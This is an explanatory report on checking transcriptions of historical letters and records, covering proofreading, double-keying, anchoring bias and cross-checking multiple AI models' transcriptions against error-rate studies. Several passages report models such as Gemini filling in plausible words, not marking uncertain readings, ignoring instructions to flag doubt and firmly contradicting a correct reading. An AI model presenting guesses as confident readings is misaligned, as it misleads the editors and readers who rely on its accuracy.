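If a word is unclear in the scan, someone from the project travels to the archive to look at the original. Each letter is examined four times, once during typing and three times in proofreading. Three people see the letter if a student types it. If an editor types it, that editor presumably sees it again at the third step, which would explain why the project promises only "at least two people". The description doesn't mention reading aloud, so the proofreadings are probably closer to visual collation.

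Repeated proofreading removes some errors much better than others. Suppose a draft contains 100 errors. Ninety are obvious, and each proofreader catches any one of them with a probability of 80%. The other ten are plausible words such as "Votes", which each proofreader catches with a probability of only 30%. If the three proofreadings are independent, the expected number of errors left is

$$90 \times 0.2^3 + 10 \times 0.7^3 \approx 0.7 + 3.4 = 4.1$$

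The three proofreadings remove 96% of the text's errors, but most of those left are plausible wrong words. AI drafts start with a larger share of such words than human-typed drafts do, so the same proofreadings may miss more of them.

The director would let AI produce only the first draft and would keep every later proofreading. An AI draft could save the transcriber time and eyestrain on a long letter, but someone would have to repair the formatting, because in the director's tests Gemini dropped underlining, confused hyphens with dashes, and rarely recognised superscripts. The project has never relied on one person's reading, even that of an experienced editor with a doctorate, and the director sees no reason to treat one model's reading differently. The editors also have to take responsibility for the text, which they can't do for words they haven't examined. Another reason to limit AI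 is that the project exists partly to train and employ students, who learn to read old handwriting by transcribing it.

### Marking what is doubtful

Even after four examinations some words remain uncertain, and editors mark them so that readers can tell a guess from a clear reading. The marks vary between editions, but these are typical:

| On the page | In the edition |
|---|---|
| A word the editor can only guess at | The guess and a question mark in square brackets: [Vetos?] |
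| Unreadable or missing text | Dots in square brackets, sometimes one per lost letter, or a note such as {two words missing} |
| A word the writer crossed out | The word with a line through it, or in angle brackets |
| A word written over another | Both words, with the later one between carets (Taylor and Fillmore project) |

Checking starts with the transcribers. The University of Virginia Press guide has them type a special code wherever they can't read the source, so that an editor can later search for the code and go straight to those places.

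AI transcriptions often don't mark words that are illegible or uncertain. FromThePage, a platform on which archives and volunteers transcribe documents, lists a willingness to write "[illegible]" among the advantages of human transcribers. The Library of Congress's *Can volunteers use AI to create transcriptions?* warns volunteers that AI inserts words that could fit, and sometimes whole lines, instead of indicating uncertainty. The director of the Taylor and Fillmore project also found that Gemini seldom identified its uncertain readings.

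In at least one case, however, a model noted where it might be wrong. Cohen was testing Gemini 3 Pro on George Boole's letter, though this was only one letter by one writer. Asking a model to mark its doubts may help. Students at Carleton College wrote a prompt that tells a model to put "[illegible]" for unreadable text and a question mark before uncertain words, as an editor would. But models can ignore such an instruction, as Gardella and colleagues found. An overseer can test this by including a few pages that experts have failed to read. If the model returns clean text for those pages, the absence of question marks elsewhere is very weak evidence that its readings are correct.

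Overwritten words cause particular trouble. The director of the Taylor and Fillmore project asked Gemini about a word that the writer had covered with another. The overlap kept the model from reading either word. When the director gave it the correct reading and explained that one word was written over another, Gemini's reply contradicted both points. An overseer who asks a model to confirm a doubtful reading should not treat a firm answer as evidence.

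Editors disagree about how to handle deletions. American University's *Transcription 101* explains that the Taylor and Fillmore project prints crossed-out words with a line through them because they show a writer changing their mind. The American Philosophical Society's *Transcription Conventions and Guidelines* tell transcribers to treat crossed-out text as illegible unless they can read it without great difficulty. A model that leaves out a deleted word has made an error under the first rule but possibly not under the second, so an overseer needs to choose a rule before counting errors.

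### Reviewers who see the machine's answer first

People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, a bias psychologists call *anchoring*. Reading aloud from the source guards against it. Experiments with AI suggestions indicate how strong the bias can be.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked crowdworkers to read 200 quotations from conversations in New York about health and vaccines, and to choose the themes that applied to each from a list of 20. Five people labelled every quotation, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Some groups worked unaided, while others saw themes that GPT-4 had suggested. The unaided workers chose 40% of GPT-4's themes. Workers who saw the suggestions chose between 81% and 87% of them, depending on how the screen presented them, and telling workers that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent this increase.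 When the screen highlighted the suggested themes in advance, the share that all five workers chose rose from 8% to 38%.

The suggestions did not save time. Unaided workers took 54 seconds per quotation on average, and those with GPT-4's suggestions took between 66 and 79 seconds, though some of that time went to an extra question about whether the suggestions were useful. Workers with suggestions were more confident in their answers. GPT-4 appeared better when Schroeder and colleagues scored it against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Its F1 score, which combines the share of correct labels a model finds with the share of its labels that are correct, rose from 0.47 to 0.79, although its output had not changed.

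The effect should be weaker in transcription than in this task, because most words on a page have one correct reading that a reviewer can see, whereas themes are a matter of judgement. The workers also weren't experts, and Schroeder and colleagues say that specialists might resist more. On check questions chosen because people usually agreed about them, workers with suggestions did not fail significantly more often than those without. A trained editor is therefore unlikely to accept "Votes" over a clearly written "Vetos" at rates close to those in the experiment. But where the ink is ambiguous, reading also becomes a matter of judgement, and an AI draft is most likely to be wrong there.

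This creates a problem for the plan to use AI for the first draft. Traditionally, the transcriber reads the manuscript without seeing a proposed reading, and everyone after that has a transcription to compare. If a model writes the draft, all the human readers start from the same suggestions, so their later agreement would be weaker evidence than it looks. A project could avoid this by having one editor read aloud from the manuscript without seeing the draft. It could also keep the human transcription, run the model afterwards, and have a computer list the differences. The transcriber would still have the eyestrain that an AI draft would have saved, but this approach fits the director's own description of AI as one more pair of eyes.

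In *Double Triangle Annotation*, Yi (2026) proposes showing reviewers two conflicting machine readings, arguing that they are then less likely to defer to either. This seems plausible, but Yi's study, which used printed French medical directories, did not compare reviewers who saw one reading with reviewers who saw two. Two readings can also mislead, since a reviewer choosing between "Votes" and "Notes" may not think of "Vetos". Yi's reviewers also made ordinary slips, and one accidentally left every field of an entry blank, losing information that the models had partly captured.

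Having people answer before they see the machine's version removes the anchoring. The University of New Hampshire paper *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* accepts this but warns that it leaves people without support in a hard task. The warning concerns grading long AI answers against complex criteria, where two people may reasonably reach different scores. It matters less for someone who can read the handwriting, because transcribers have always read without help.

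### Editors who start from an AI draft

Some editors find AI drafts worth having. One contributor to FromThePage had been putting off a set of account books in a difficult script. The entries run over several lines and five columns, with prices in Virginia shillings and pence beside totals in dollars and cents. A volunteer who had worked on the same man's diaries was too intimidated to work on them. Gemini produced a draft with the columns in place. It contained mistakes, but the contributor could correct them while concentrating on the accounts instead of the table formatting. The risk of anchoring is easier to accept in this case because the books would otherwise have remained untranscribed for the time being. FromThePage has also found that volunteers now take on much harder material.

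According to FromThePage (2026), it flags and logs every use of AI in a transcription. For each page, it also stores the reasoning the model returned and the model's error rates against the human-edited text. These error rates are too low if the human text began as the model's draft, as with the Transkribus draft that Humphries and colleagues corrected. Any error the editor missed counts as a correct reading, so less careful editing makes the model look more accurate. An overseer should ask whether the person who made the comparison text had seen the draft first.

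### Which rules survive a large collection

Several editorial rules take little more work to follow for 40,000 pages than for 400. A project can log the model, its settings and the date for every page, keep the raw output separate from later corrections, and ask the model to put a searchable mark at every doubtful word. It can also tell readers how it checked the text and whether anyone looked at the originals. Editors turn off AutoCorrect before they start, and the person overseeing an AI transcription can likewise skip any automatic "correction" step.

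The rule about who should check a transcription also applies to AI transcriptions. The Library of Congress tells volunteers that if they use AI because they can't read the handwriting, they probably can't check its output either. Such a reviewer can spot nonsense but couldn't tell whether a name in a medieval lawsuit is "Elryngton" or "Baryngton".

Full proofreading does not carry over to large AI transcription projects. The first volume of the Taylor and Fillmore letters, published in August 2026, contains 369 letters and four enclosures, according to American University's announcement. Examining each one four times means about 1,500 examinations, in a project that began in 2020 and also had to find and annotate the letters. *Sustainable efficiency*, a post on Transkribus' own blog, describes how a team of two at the University of Georgia transcribed 20,000 pages in two months. To examine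 each page four times in the same period, each of them would have had to check more than 900 pages every working day, or about one every half minute.

Late proofreading also depends on small numbers, because the editor has to have come to know the writers. A model with fixed settings doesn't improve from the first page to the last, but the people checking it do, so at the end they can recheck the earliest pages, which they first checked when they knew the handwriting least. They can limit trips to the archive to the few doubtful words on which an important claim depends. For the rest of a large collection, the project should follow the editors' own rule about unverified text and tell readers which pages nobody has checked.

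## What does typing a text twice catch, and what does it miss?

Archives and publishers with too many pages to proofread often pay for *double-keying*. Two people type the same text without seeing each other's work, software lists the places where their versions differ, and a third person checks those places against the page. This catches mistakes that only one typist makes, but if both make the same mistake, it stays in the text as a *shared error*. When the German Text Archive proofread a sample of its double-keyed printed books, it found about one error in every 12,000 characters. There is less evidence on handwritten texts.

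### From two typed copies to one text

1. Both typists receive the same page images and the same written rules, which cover matters such as old spellings and unreadable words.
2. Each types the whole text independently.
3. Software collates the two versions, meaning that it lines them up and lists every difference.
4. An adjudicator looks at the page image for each difference and decides what it says.

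In the presidential letter, one typist might type "Vetos" and the other "Votes". Software would list the difference even though both words fit the sentence, which is the main advantage of double-keying over proofreading.

The adjudicator's work grows with the number of disagreements, so clear typing rules save time. If one typist keeps "Vetos" and the other modernises it to "Vetoes", the adjudicator has to settle a difference that a rule could have prevented. Handwritten prose can produce many disagreements; the two ATHAAR transcribers, for example, differed on about one word in nine. Brumfield (2012), in *Quality Control for Crowdsourced Transcription*, observed that volunteer projects mainly used independent entry for records that divide easily into fields, such as census entries and ships' logs. For long passages of prose, they usually had volunteers correct a single shared transcription.

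### How software lines up the two versions

Suppose a line of the letter reads "the late Vetos have greatly alarmed Congress". The second typist misreads one word and skips another:

| | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typist A | the | late | Vetos | have | greatly | alarmed | Congress |
| Typist B, word by word | the | late | Votes | have | alarmed | Congress | – |
| Typist B, aligned | the | late | Votes | have | – | alarmed | Congress |

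Comparing the two versions word by word according to position gives four differences, because every word after the skipped one is out of place. On a full page, one skipped word would produce hundreds. Collation software avoids this by finding the *minimum edit distance*, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one version into the other. The character error rate (CER) uses the same count.

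Let $D(i,j)$ be the minimum number of edits between the first $i$ words of version A and the first $j$ words of version B. The software works it out from shorter stretches of text:

$$D(i,j) = \min \begin{cases} D(i-1,j) + 1 & \text{(A has a word that B lacks)} \\ D(i,j-1) + 1 & \text{(B has a word that A lacks)} \\ D(i-1,j-1) + c & \text{(pair the two words)} \end{cases}$$

Here $c$ is 0 if the two words match and 1 if they don't. When one version has no words, the distance is the number of words in the other.

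After four words on each side, the distance is 1 because "Vetos" and "Votes" differ. Treating "greatly" as skipped raises the distance to 2, and the last two words then match without adding to it. Pairing "greatly" with "alarmed" would also raise the distance to 2, but typist A's "alarmed" would then have no match, bringing the total to 3. The software keeps the alignment with the smaller distance and lists two differences for the adjudicator.

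Typing a text twice and comparing the copies works well for catching skipped words and lines, but less well when the typists enter passages in different orders. As with character error rate (CER), the comparison counts those differences as errors even if both typists read every word correctly.

### The German Text Archive study

Haaf, Wiegand and Geyken (2013), in *Measuring the Correctness of Double-Keying*, checked 7,208 pages (9.9 million characters) from 170 printed books published between 1780 and 1899. The typists were not native speakers of German. Twenty-two proofreaders compared the typed text with the page images and reported 2,758 problems. Of these, 830 were transcription errors, about one every nine pages. The rest included layout coding problems and misprints in the books themselves.

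The study gives an accuracy of 99.9909%, or 91 errors per million characters. The errors are counted as edits, so one mistake can count more than once. For example, a typist who reads "nun" as "mm" makes one mistake that takes three edits to correct.

Companies that sell double-keying generally advertise accuracy of 99.95% to 99.98%, or 200 to 500 errors per million characters. Haaf and colleagues note that such figures usually come from small samples, with little information about what was proofread. The archive's texts were more accurate than these companies advertise, but had about three times as many errors as allowed by the 99.997% accuracy foreseen in German Research Foundation guidelines.

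The age of the book made a large difference:

| Published | Errors per million characters |
|---|---|
| 1780–1799 | 281 |
| 1800–1819 | 142 |
| 1820–1839 | 57 |
| 1840–1859 | 24 |
| 1860–1879 | 25 |
| 1880–1899 | 34 |

The average was 91 errors per million characters, but the 18th-century books had about three times as many, so an overseer who applied the average to a collection of them would expect too few errors. Haaf and colleagues suggest that this is because the older prints were in worse condition and used more ornate type. Fiction from 1780 to 1799 had about 507 errors per million characters and was the only one of 24 groups to fall below the advertised accuracy range. Genre and typeface otherwise mattered little, and Fraktur, the old German blackletter, was transcribed almost as accurately as roman type.

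Many mistakes involved letters that look alike:

| Letters confused | On the page | As typed |
|---|---|---|
| f and ſ (long s) | tiefſter | tieffter |
| u and n | Abſcheu | Abſchen |
| b and h | geben | gehen |
| r and t | neigten | neigren |
| V and B | Vetter | Better |
| l and i | eilig | ellig |

Some of these mistakes are easy to find afterwards because they produce letter combinations that are rare in German. The archive compiled a list of these combinations, such as the "cb" in "päbstlicben", and searches its other books for them. A person has to check each result, since the printer may have made the mistake. The search can't find "gehen" (to go) typed for "geben" (to give), or "Luſt" (desire) for "Luft" (air), because the mistyped word is also an ordinary German word. Haaf and colleagues say such cases occurred occasionally but don't give a number.

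The figure of 830 is a minimum because proofreaders miss errors too. Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, cite error rates of 16% to 30% for human inspection in other fields. If the archive's proofreaders missed that share of the errors, the pages contained roughly 990 to 1,190. Haaf and colleagues also think the archive's detailed guidelines and labelled examples on the page images probably improved the results. A project that sends a vendor only scans might do worse.

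### Why two typists make the same mistake

When a finished double-keyed text contains an error, usually either both typists made it or the adjudicator chose the wrong reading. The study doesn't separate these two causes, but its examples suggest several ways two careful people could reach the same wrong reading.

Typing a text twice misses errors that both typists make. A shape can mislead both of them, such as a long s with a worn edge. Their knowledge of the language can also lead both to correct a misprint. One book has "drs" for "des" (of the), and the typed text has "des" with no note of the change. The typing rules can also cause shared errors. Fraktur normally has one capital letter for both I and J, and the archive told typists to enter it as I before a consonant and J before a vowel. In one word that should have begun with "In", the printer had set "u" instead of "n", so the rule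 produced J. Any typist who followed the rule would make the same error, so hiring a third would not help. The archive changed the rule so that typists always enter J.

Handwriting gives readers more chances to make the same mistake. *Classifying the Mistakes We Make When We Transcribe* (Brumfield, 2021) lists misread letters, accidentally modernised spellings and skipped lines as typical human errors. Two people are unlikely to skip the same line by chance, but they could easily modernise the same word or misread the same letter.

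A few ambiguous letters can make double-keying much less effective. Suppose a page has 1,000 characters, ten of them ambiguous. Each typist has a 30% chance of misreading each ambiguous letter, always as the same wrong letter, and mistypes one in a thousand of the other 990 characters. Each typist then makes about four errors per page, one slip and three misreadings. Comparing the two versions exposes nearly all the slips, but both typists misread the same letter an average of $10 \times 0.3^2 = 0.9$ times per page. Double-keying therefore removes about three quarters of the errors, and nearly all that remain are misread letters. If each typist's four errors were equally likely to fall anywhere on the page, both typists would make a mistake at the same character only about once in 60 pages.

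### Double entry from handwritten records

Ryan, Duffy and colleagues (2018), in *Integrating Data Rescue into the Classroom*, tested double entry on Irish rainfall records, most of which volunteer observers had written by hand. Each of 142 geography students typed 18 annual sheets, and each sheet went to two students. Software compared the two versions of each sheet, and two staff members settled the differences by checking the scans, which took a matter of hours. Compared with the settled version, under 1% of the students' entries were wrong, and 62% of their 2,556 files had no errors.

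This is the error rate of one student before comparison with the other. The error rate of the final data is unknown, because a wrong value would count as correct if both students typed it. Ryan and colleagues consider such agreement unlikely. The project collected 1.32 million daily values (Ryan, Murphy and colleagues, 2020, *Ireland's pre-1940 daily rainfall records*). If each student got 1% of values wrong and the errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 130 of them. But a badly written figure would be hard for both students to read, so the true number could be higher.

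Most of the students' errors were correct values in the wrong place. They typed down the columns, one month at a time, and a misplaced value sometimes pushed the rest of the month onto the wrong dates. The software compared the sheets cell by cell, so it flagged every shifted value. Aligning the sheets would have shown where the shift began. Met Éireann, Ireland's weather service, had already had 274 of the sheets typed once, row by row. That version had errors on more sheets than the students' did (49% against 39%), but 85% of its faulty sheets had fewer than five errors.

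The project also used checks that didn't need a second typist. The students' spreadsheet added up each month's rainfall, and the students could compare the sum with the total the observer had written. Staff later checked unusually high and low values against the original records. These checks can reveal an error both typists made, if it is large enough to noticeably change the total or make the value look odd. Teleti (2026), in *Weather Rescue at Sea*, describes similar checks that compare barometer readings with what is normal for the climate. Letters rarely contain anything that allows comparable checks.

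People disagree more when the handwriting is difficult. In *More efficient manual review of automatically transcribed tabular data* (Pedersen, Johansen and colleagues, 2023), several people independently reviewed 9,000 images of handwritten occupation codes from Norway's 1950 census. They agreed on 86.43% of the images and disagreed on 8.96%. The images showed the codes a machine-learning model had been least confident about, so they were probably harder to read than average. The 8.96% doesn't include any codes that the reviewers agreed on but got wrong.

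### How much the second typist adds

The German study measured only finished texts, so it can't show how many errors a single typist would have left. Garza and colleagues pooled published error rates from clinical research, where staff type values from structured forms. Single entry left errors in 0.29% of fields and double entry in 0.14%. Halving the error rate is a modest result, because fewer than one field in 100,000 should have stayed wrong if the two typists' errors were independent.

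The comparison is rough because the two rates come largely from different studies, few of them controlled, and researchers counted errors in different ways. The ranges suggest a larger benefit. Single entry left between 4 and 650 errors per 10,000 fields, and double entry between 4 and 33. Some projects with one typist were as accurate as the best with two, but the worst had about 20 times as many errors as the worst with two.

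Double entry also can't correct mistakes made before the typing starts. In the same review, staff who found values in patients' medical records and copied them onto forms got 6.57% of fields wrong. Two typists would both reproduce a wrong value from such a form. According to a talk published by FromThePage, a US state archive built an index of death certificates from older printed indexes without knowing that these had an error rate of 10%. Typing them once added another 4% to 5%. A second typist could have caught many of the typing errors, but none of those already in the printed indexes.

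Data managers prefer double entry, while documentary editors prefer to check a text by reading it aloud. *An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry*, which covers four drug trials, cites earlier research to call double entry far superior to reading aloud or visual checking. It says this holds even when one person enters the data twice. That makes sense for trial forms, where many errors are probably typing slips that wouldn't recur. But someone who misreads an unclear word in a letter may well misread it the same way again, so the result may not apply to the manuscripts that editors check.

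Projects sometimes treat agreement between two entries as proof of accuracy. In *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa*, double entries at four study sites differed on 0.02% to 2.12% of values. After supervisors corrected the differences, the paper gave the final error rate as 0%, but any error that appeared in both entries would have remained. Dahl and colleagues are more careful about their printed register of physicians. They describe the manual version's error rate as unknown, even though two typists and a checker produced it.

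### Votes, tie-breakers and volunteers

Old Weather, a volunteer project that ran from 2010 to 2012, transcribed weather readings from Royal Navy logbooks. At first, ten volunteers independently entered the same information, and the software took the majority reading. Brumfield reports that the team reduced the number to three after finding the quality indistinguishable, but gives no error rates. *oldWeather1&2* reports that more than 16,000 volunteers contributed and that the project covered about 350,000 pages. At two minutes per page, three entries took about 35,000 hours of work, while ten would have taken about 117,000.

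A majority vote saves the adjudicator's time, but it can let more errors through than double-keying does. Suppose each reader has a 30% chance of misreading an ambiguous letter in the same way. Two typists agree on the wrong letter 9% of the time, and an adjudicator sees every case in which they differ. With three volunteers, at least two choose the wrong letter about 22% of the time, and the vote accepts it even if the third was right. Sending every split vote to a person would cut this to about 3%, but would mean more checking. The Old Weather project used votes but also checked the data for accuracy and consistency before sending it to the Met Office, the British weather service, according to the University of Sheffield's *Old Weather*.

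Other projects send disagreements to an expert. FamilySearch, a genealogy organisation, used experienced volunteers as adjudicators. Brumfield describes a system that promoted people who had completed many transcriptions that either matched the other volunteer's or were chosen when the two differed. This rewarded agreement as well as accuracy, so a volunteer who made the same mistakes as others could also be promoted. In a FamilySearch forum thread, *where do i find accuracy of indexing projects*, a user calls this the "old system" and recalls that adjudicators who hadn't read a project's instructions made many mistakes. An overseer should therefore also check a sample of the adjudicator's decisions.

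Brumfield also suggested giving disputed entries to new volunteers until a clear majority emerged. This would need a limit, because volunteers might never agree on an entry that nobody can read.

Volunteers still do this work. Zooniverse's *Irish Weather Rescue* (2025) asks them to transcribe more than 3.5 million handwritten rainfall observations and is 97% complete. An archive of private letters may find it harder to attract enough volunteers, and paying typists is expensive. Dahl and colleagues put the price of double-keying their printed register at €14.70 a page, and typists would probably charge more for handwriting. The machine reading of the Tsiolkovsky papers cost about a tenth of a cent per scan, so a second reading would add very little.

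## Can two AI models take the place of two typists?

Machine reading is cheap enough for a project to have several models transcribe every page and compare the results, as it would with two typists. In Humphries's test on English handwriting, this comparison exposed about three quarters of the wrong words and left only about 4% of the text for a person to check. It missed the other quarter because all the models had made the same mistakes.

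### How the comparison works

The procedure is double-keying with models in place of typists. Each model transcribes the same page image without seeing another's output, and a person settles only the places where the transcriptions differ. Words the models agree on go into the final text unchecked.

Running the same model twice is a poor substitute for a second typist. At the settings Humphries used, Gemini transcribes a page almost identically each time, so a second run would repeat most of the first run's errors. In *TableVision*, Zhou and Snyder (2026) had models from Anthropic's Claude family read printed election returns twice. They warn that the second pass adds evidence but does not make the errors independent. Pairing models from different companies should work better, because differences in design and training data ought to produce different mistakes.

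### Three models on fifty pages

Humphries reported his test in the follow-up post on Generative History. He took Gemini 3 Pro's transcription of his fifty English pages as the baseline, then had Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 transcribe the same images. Wherever either of them differed from the baseline, he flagged the place for review. This produced 374 flags, or about seven a page. Counting each flag as one word, and ignoring errors in capitals and punctuation, the results were:

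| | Words | Wrong in the baseline | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 374 | 106 | 28% |
| Not flagged | 9,686 | 33 | 0.3% |
| Whole text | 10,060 | 139 | 1.4% |

A flagged word was about 80 times as likely to be wrong as an unflagged one. A reviewer checking words at random would have had to read about 7,700 to find 106 errors.

Nearly three quarters of the flags were false alarms, where Gemini had been right. A reviewer who keeps confirming Gemini's reading may start to do so out of habit. Humphries's final figures assume the reviewer made no mistakes, since they count all 106 flagged errors as corrected and no correct word as changed. If a reviewer chose wrongly at 5% of the flagged places, the text would contain about 52 wrong words instead of 33.

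Humphries's team has built this kind of review into ArchivePearl, a transcription tool that highlights each doubtful word in both the transcription and the image. He says a check takes a few seconds. The drawback of this quick check is that the reviewer sees the machine's transcription before examining the handwriting.

After correction, the word error rate (WER) was 0.33% on the looser score, but the strict WER fell only from 4.42% to 3.53%. Most of the remaining errors were in capitals and punctuation, so an editor who needs those to be exact would still have most of the proofreading to do. The looser character error rate (CER) was 0.23%, or 2,300 errors per million characters, about 25 times the rate the German Text Archive found in its double-keyed books. But those books were printed, and Humphries did not have two people type his fifty pages, so we can't conclude from the gap that typists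 would have done better on his pages.

The test also used three models, and Humphries doesn't report how many errors each comparison caught. Gemini 3.5 Flash comes from the same company as the baseline model, so the comparison with Claude may have caught most of them. An overseer who can run only one comparison can't tell from these results how many errors it would catch. For some collections, there is also little choice of models to compare. A commenter on the post who works on Polish handwriting said that no other model matches Gemini there, which leaves only the two Gemini models.

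### The 33 errors that all three models shared

In about a third of the 33 shared errors, the models modernised or corrected a spelling. One writer spelled an animal's name "Mooss", and all three models wrote "Moose". Humphries notes that the models usually keep old spellings, and suggests that they fail on ones that are extremely improbable given their training data. Models from different companies are trained on much the same kind of English, so "Moose" would be the more probable spelling for all of them.

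Another third of the errors were in page numbers and words on damaged parts of the page. The models differed from the reference mainly in how they handled the damage. A torn word might appear as "pow[er]", "pow" or "[illegible]", and some of these would not count as errors under a different transcription rule.

The last ten were five omissions, two small insertions and three misread dates or numbers. The omissions are surprising because two typists would seldom skip the same word by chance, but all three models did so five times in fifty pages.

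The three misread dates and numbers matter most to anyone building a database. At a rate of three per fifty pages, a collection of 40,000 pages would contain about 2,400 wrong dates and numbers that comparing these models would not reveal. Three cases are too few for a good estimate, so the true number could be several times higher or lower.

In a table, arithmetic can sometimes expose such an error. On a printed page of Minnesota election returns, a typist and Amazon's table-reading software both read a broken "42" as "12". Zhou and Snyder could tell something was wrong because the column didn't add up to its printed total.

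The three models shared 24% of the baseline's errors. A small test on Manchu, a very different script, gave a similar share, 21%. In *Combining Synthetic and Real Data for Low-Resource Historical OCR* (2026), the best of three recognisers misread 28 of 753 words, and the other two gave exactly the same wrong reading for six of those 28.

### Why one model should not correct another

Letting a second model correct the first would save the reviewer's time, but it no longer helped with the newest models Humphries tried. Gemini was right at 268 of his 374 flagged places, which helps to explain why. If the other two models had overwritten its reading wherever they differed from it, they would have corrected at most 106 words and introduced errors in 268.

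A correcting model therefore needs a way to choose which disagreements to act on, but when two models are about equally accurate, a disagreement gives little indication of which one is wrong. Flagging disagreements for a reviewer avoids this problem, because a bad suggestion takes only a few seconds of the reviewer's time and doesn't change the text.

In a recent contest on printed newspapers and books, correction helped most when the draft was poor. Ehrmann, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *ICDAR 2026 HIPE-OCRepair Competition on LLM-Assisted OCR Post-Correction for Historical Documents*, asked teams to correct machine-read text without access to the page images. The best system cut the character error rate from 5.5% to 0.8% on the noisiest set of German books, but only from 0.40% to 0.29% on the cleanest set. The winning team had trained its model further on historical documents and added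 a step that checked for suspicious corrections and retried them.

Simpler systems sometimes made the texts worse. One team gave a small general model instructions but no extra training. It improved at least 59% of the French passages, but their overall error rate rose from 1.76% to 1.85% because the model added more errors to other passages than it removed from these. An overseer who looked at a few corrected passages would probably have approved the system.

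### Two pairs of models, two juries and a reviewer

Reviewers make mistakes too, and Yi designed *Double Triangle Annotation* to catch them as well as the models' errors. It runs the whole procedure twice with different models and different people, then compares the two results:

1. Two models extract the same fields from a page. The software accepts a field if they agree, and a person, whom Yi calls a jury, settles it if they don't.
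2. Another two models and another jury do the same, independently.
3. A final reviewer settles the fields on which the two finished versions differ.

Yi measured the accuracy of this procedure on one page of a French medical directory printed in 1887. The page has 76 entries and about 380 fields, such as names, addresses and consulting hours. Two people had transcribed it without AI, and their reconciled version served as the reference.

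| Stage | WER of the two inputs | WER afterwards | Fields the person corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-VL, with the first jury | 8.7% and 4.4% | 3.0% | 70 |
| Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4, with the second jury | 6.9% and 14.1% | 0.8% | 100 |
| Final reviewer | 3.0% and 0.8% | 0.3% | 16 |

The first jury started with the better pair of models but produced the worse text, partly because the juror accidentally left an entry blank. The final review fixed most of that damage. This is good evidence for a second check on human decisions, which Humphries's procedure lacks.

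The final WER of 0.003 comes from a single page. The final reviewer was also the second jury, a researcher on the project with intermediate French, so in the last round this person chose between their own earlier decisions and someone else's. Yi argues that a separate reviewer could only do better, which makes 0.003 an upper bound. That may be true for this page, but other pages could be more crowded or faded.

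Two errors survived, and several readers missed each one. In one, the accent on the surname "Douvillé" had printed as a faint dot. Llama and Grok both left out the accent, so the second jury had no disagreement to settle. Qwen also left it out, Claude skipped the entry, and the first jury left the entry blank. The blank sent the name to the final reviewer, who had also been the second jury and accepted "Douville" from the version they had approved in that role.

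The other word breaks across a line after "Tai-", and the reference has "Taibout". Claude, Qwen and Llama all read "Taitbout". Grok read "Taihout", but the second jury chose "Taitbout". The two versions then matched, so the final reviewer never saw the word. It appears where the entry gives the doctor's address, and Paris has a rue Taitbout, though Yi calls the word a surname. The models may have supplied a street name from their training data, or they may have read the page correctly and the reference is wrong.

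Yi's case for the method depends on the models making independent errors. If they did, and the people made no mistakes, the chance that all four models get a field wrong would be

$$0.087 \times 0.044 \times 0.069 \times 0.141 \approx 0.00004$$

That is about one field in 27,000, or one every 70 pages of this size. Yi found two on the first page. People contributed to both, but in each case several models had already made the same mistake.

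Yi then applied the method to a sample of 105 pages, split into 210 columns, and reports that the models agreed on over 85% of fields. This figure covers only 60 columns, because Yi had dropped the 150 where the models disagreed too often or there were too many distinct fields. Over all 210, the two pairs of models agreed on 80% and 75% of fields. Leaving out hard columns is reasonable when building a test set, but an archive that did so would lose most of its pages.

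To estimate how many accepted fields were wrong, Yi had a person check one from each of the 60 columns. The person found no errors, which is reassuring but weak evidence. If 1% of accepted fields were wrong, a sample of 60 would still contain no errors more than half the time ($0.99^{60} \approx 0.55$), and the whole set would contain more than a hundred unchecked errors.

### Machine workflows against two typists

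Dahl and colleagues compared machine transcription with double-keying on a much larger scale. Their source, the 1912 and 1921 editions of the American Medical Directory, is also printed, and each edition has roughly 140,000 to 150,000 entries. Two typists and a checker had transcribed both editions in 2022, before language models were available for such work, so no AI draft could have influenced their transcriptions.

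The researchers tested five workflows. Four began with text from Azure, Microsoft's commercial optical character recognition (OCR) service, and one used the open-source OCR model Chandra. *Precision* is the share of a workflow's records that match a typed record, and *recall* is the share of typed records that the workflow found.

| Workflow | Source of the text | 1912 precision / recall | 1921 precision / recall |
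|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Azure text and the page image | 94.9% / 94.4% | 94.1% / 94.1% |
| Fixed rules written by coding agents | Azure text | 97.5% / 97.4% | 96.7% / 97.5% |
| DeepSeek | Azure text | 97.7% / 95.9% | 96.1% / 95.1% |
| DeepSeek | Chandra text | 96.5% / 93.6% | 94.9% / 92.7% |
| Gemini and fixed rules combined | As for the two parts | 97.7% / 97.8% | 98.0% / 98.3% |

Combining two workflows brought both measures to about 98%, though the gain over the fixed rules alone was modest. For 1921, the rules missed about 3,200 typed records, and adding Gemini reduced this by a third. For 1912, the rules missed a similar number, and adding Gemini reduced it by only a sixth. Software chose between differing readings by fixed conventions, so the test shows what a second machine reading adds without a human reviewer.

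The 98% also refers to finding records, which the researchers matched mainly by page and name, so a matched record can still contain a wrong year. Agreement on counties in 1921 was about 91% in the software's raw output and 97% after cleaning. Dahl and colleagues chose the cleaning rule by comparing candidates with the typed text, which an overseer without a reference could not do.

Some of the five workflows rely on the same Azure text, so they are not five separate readers. If Azure misread a physician's birth year, printed as '75, as '73, the fixed rules and DeepSeek would both take 1873 from that text. Their agreement would not be evidence that the year is correct, because neither looked at the page. Documentary editors have the same problem when several of them check a transcription against one recording.

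Agreement between two workflows can be stronger evidence for some fields of a record than for others. The Gemini workflow reads birth years and medical schools from the image, so when it agrees with the fixed rules on a birth year, two systems have usually read the image. It takes towns and counties from the Azure text, so agreement on a town reflects only one reading of the image. It also uses the Azure text for details it failed to find in the image, which happened in 2,958 records for 1921. The Chandra workflow has its own OCR text but shares its language model and instructions with the other DeepSeek workflow, so both could make the same mistake when sorting the text into fields or assigning a doctor to a town. Before relying on agreement, an overseer should list which software read the image for each field.

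These figures measure agreement with typists whose own error rate is unknown. In the 1921 records that Dahl and colleagues could match, Gemini and the fixed rules both differed from the typists on 64 of about 107,700 birth years and 318 of about 117,000 medical schools. The typists may have been wrong in some of these cases. The researchers plan to check disagreements against the page images and to build a separate sample that people have verified against the scans. That sample could also reveal entries that the typists and the machines all got wrong.

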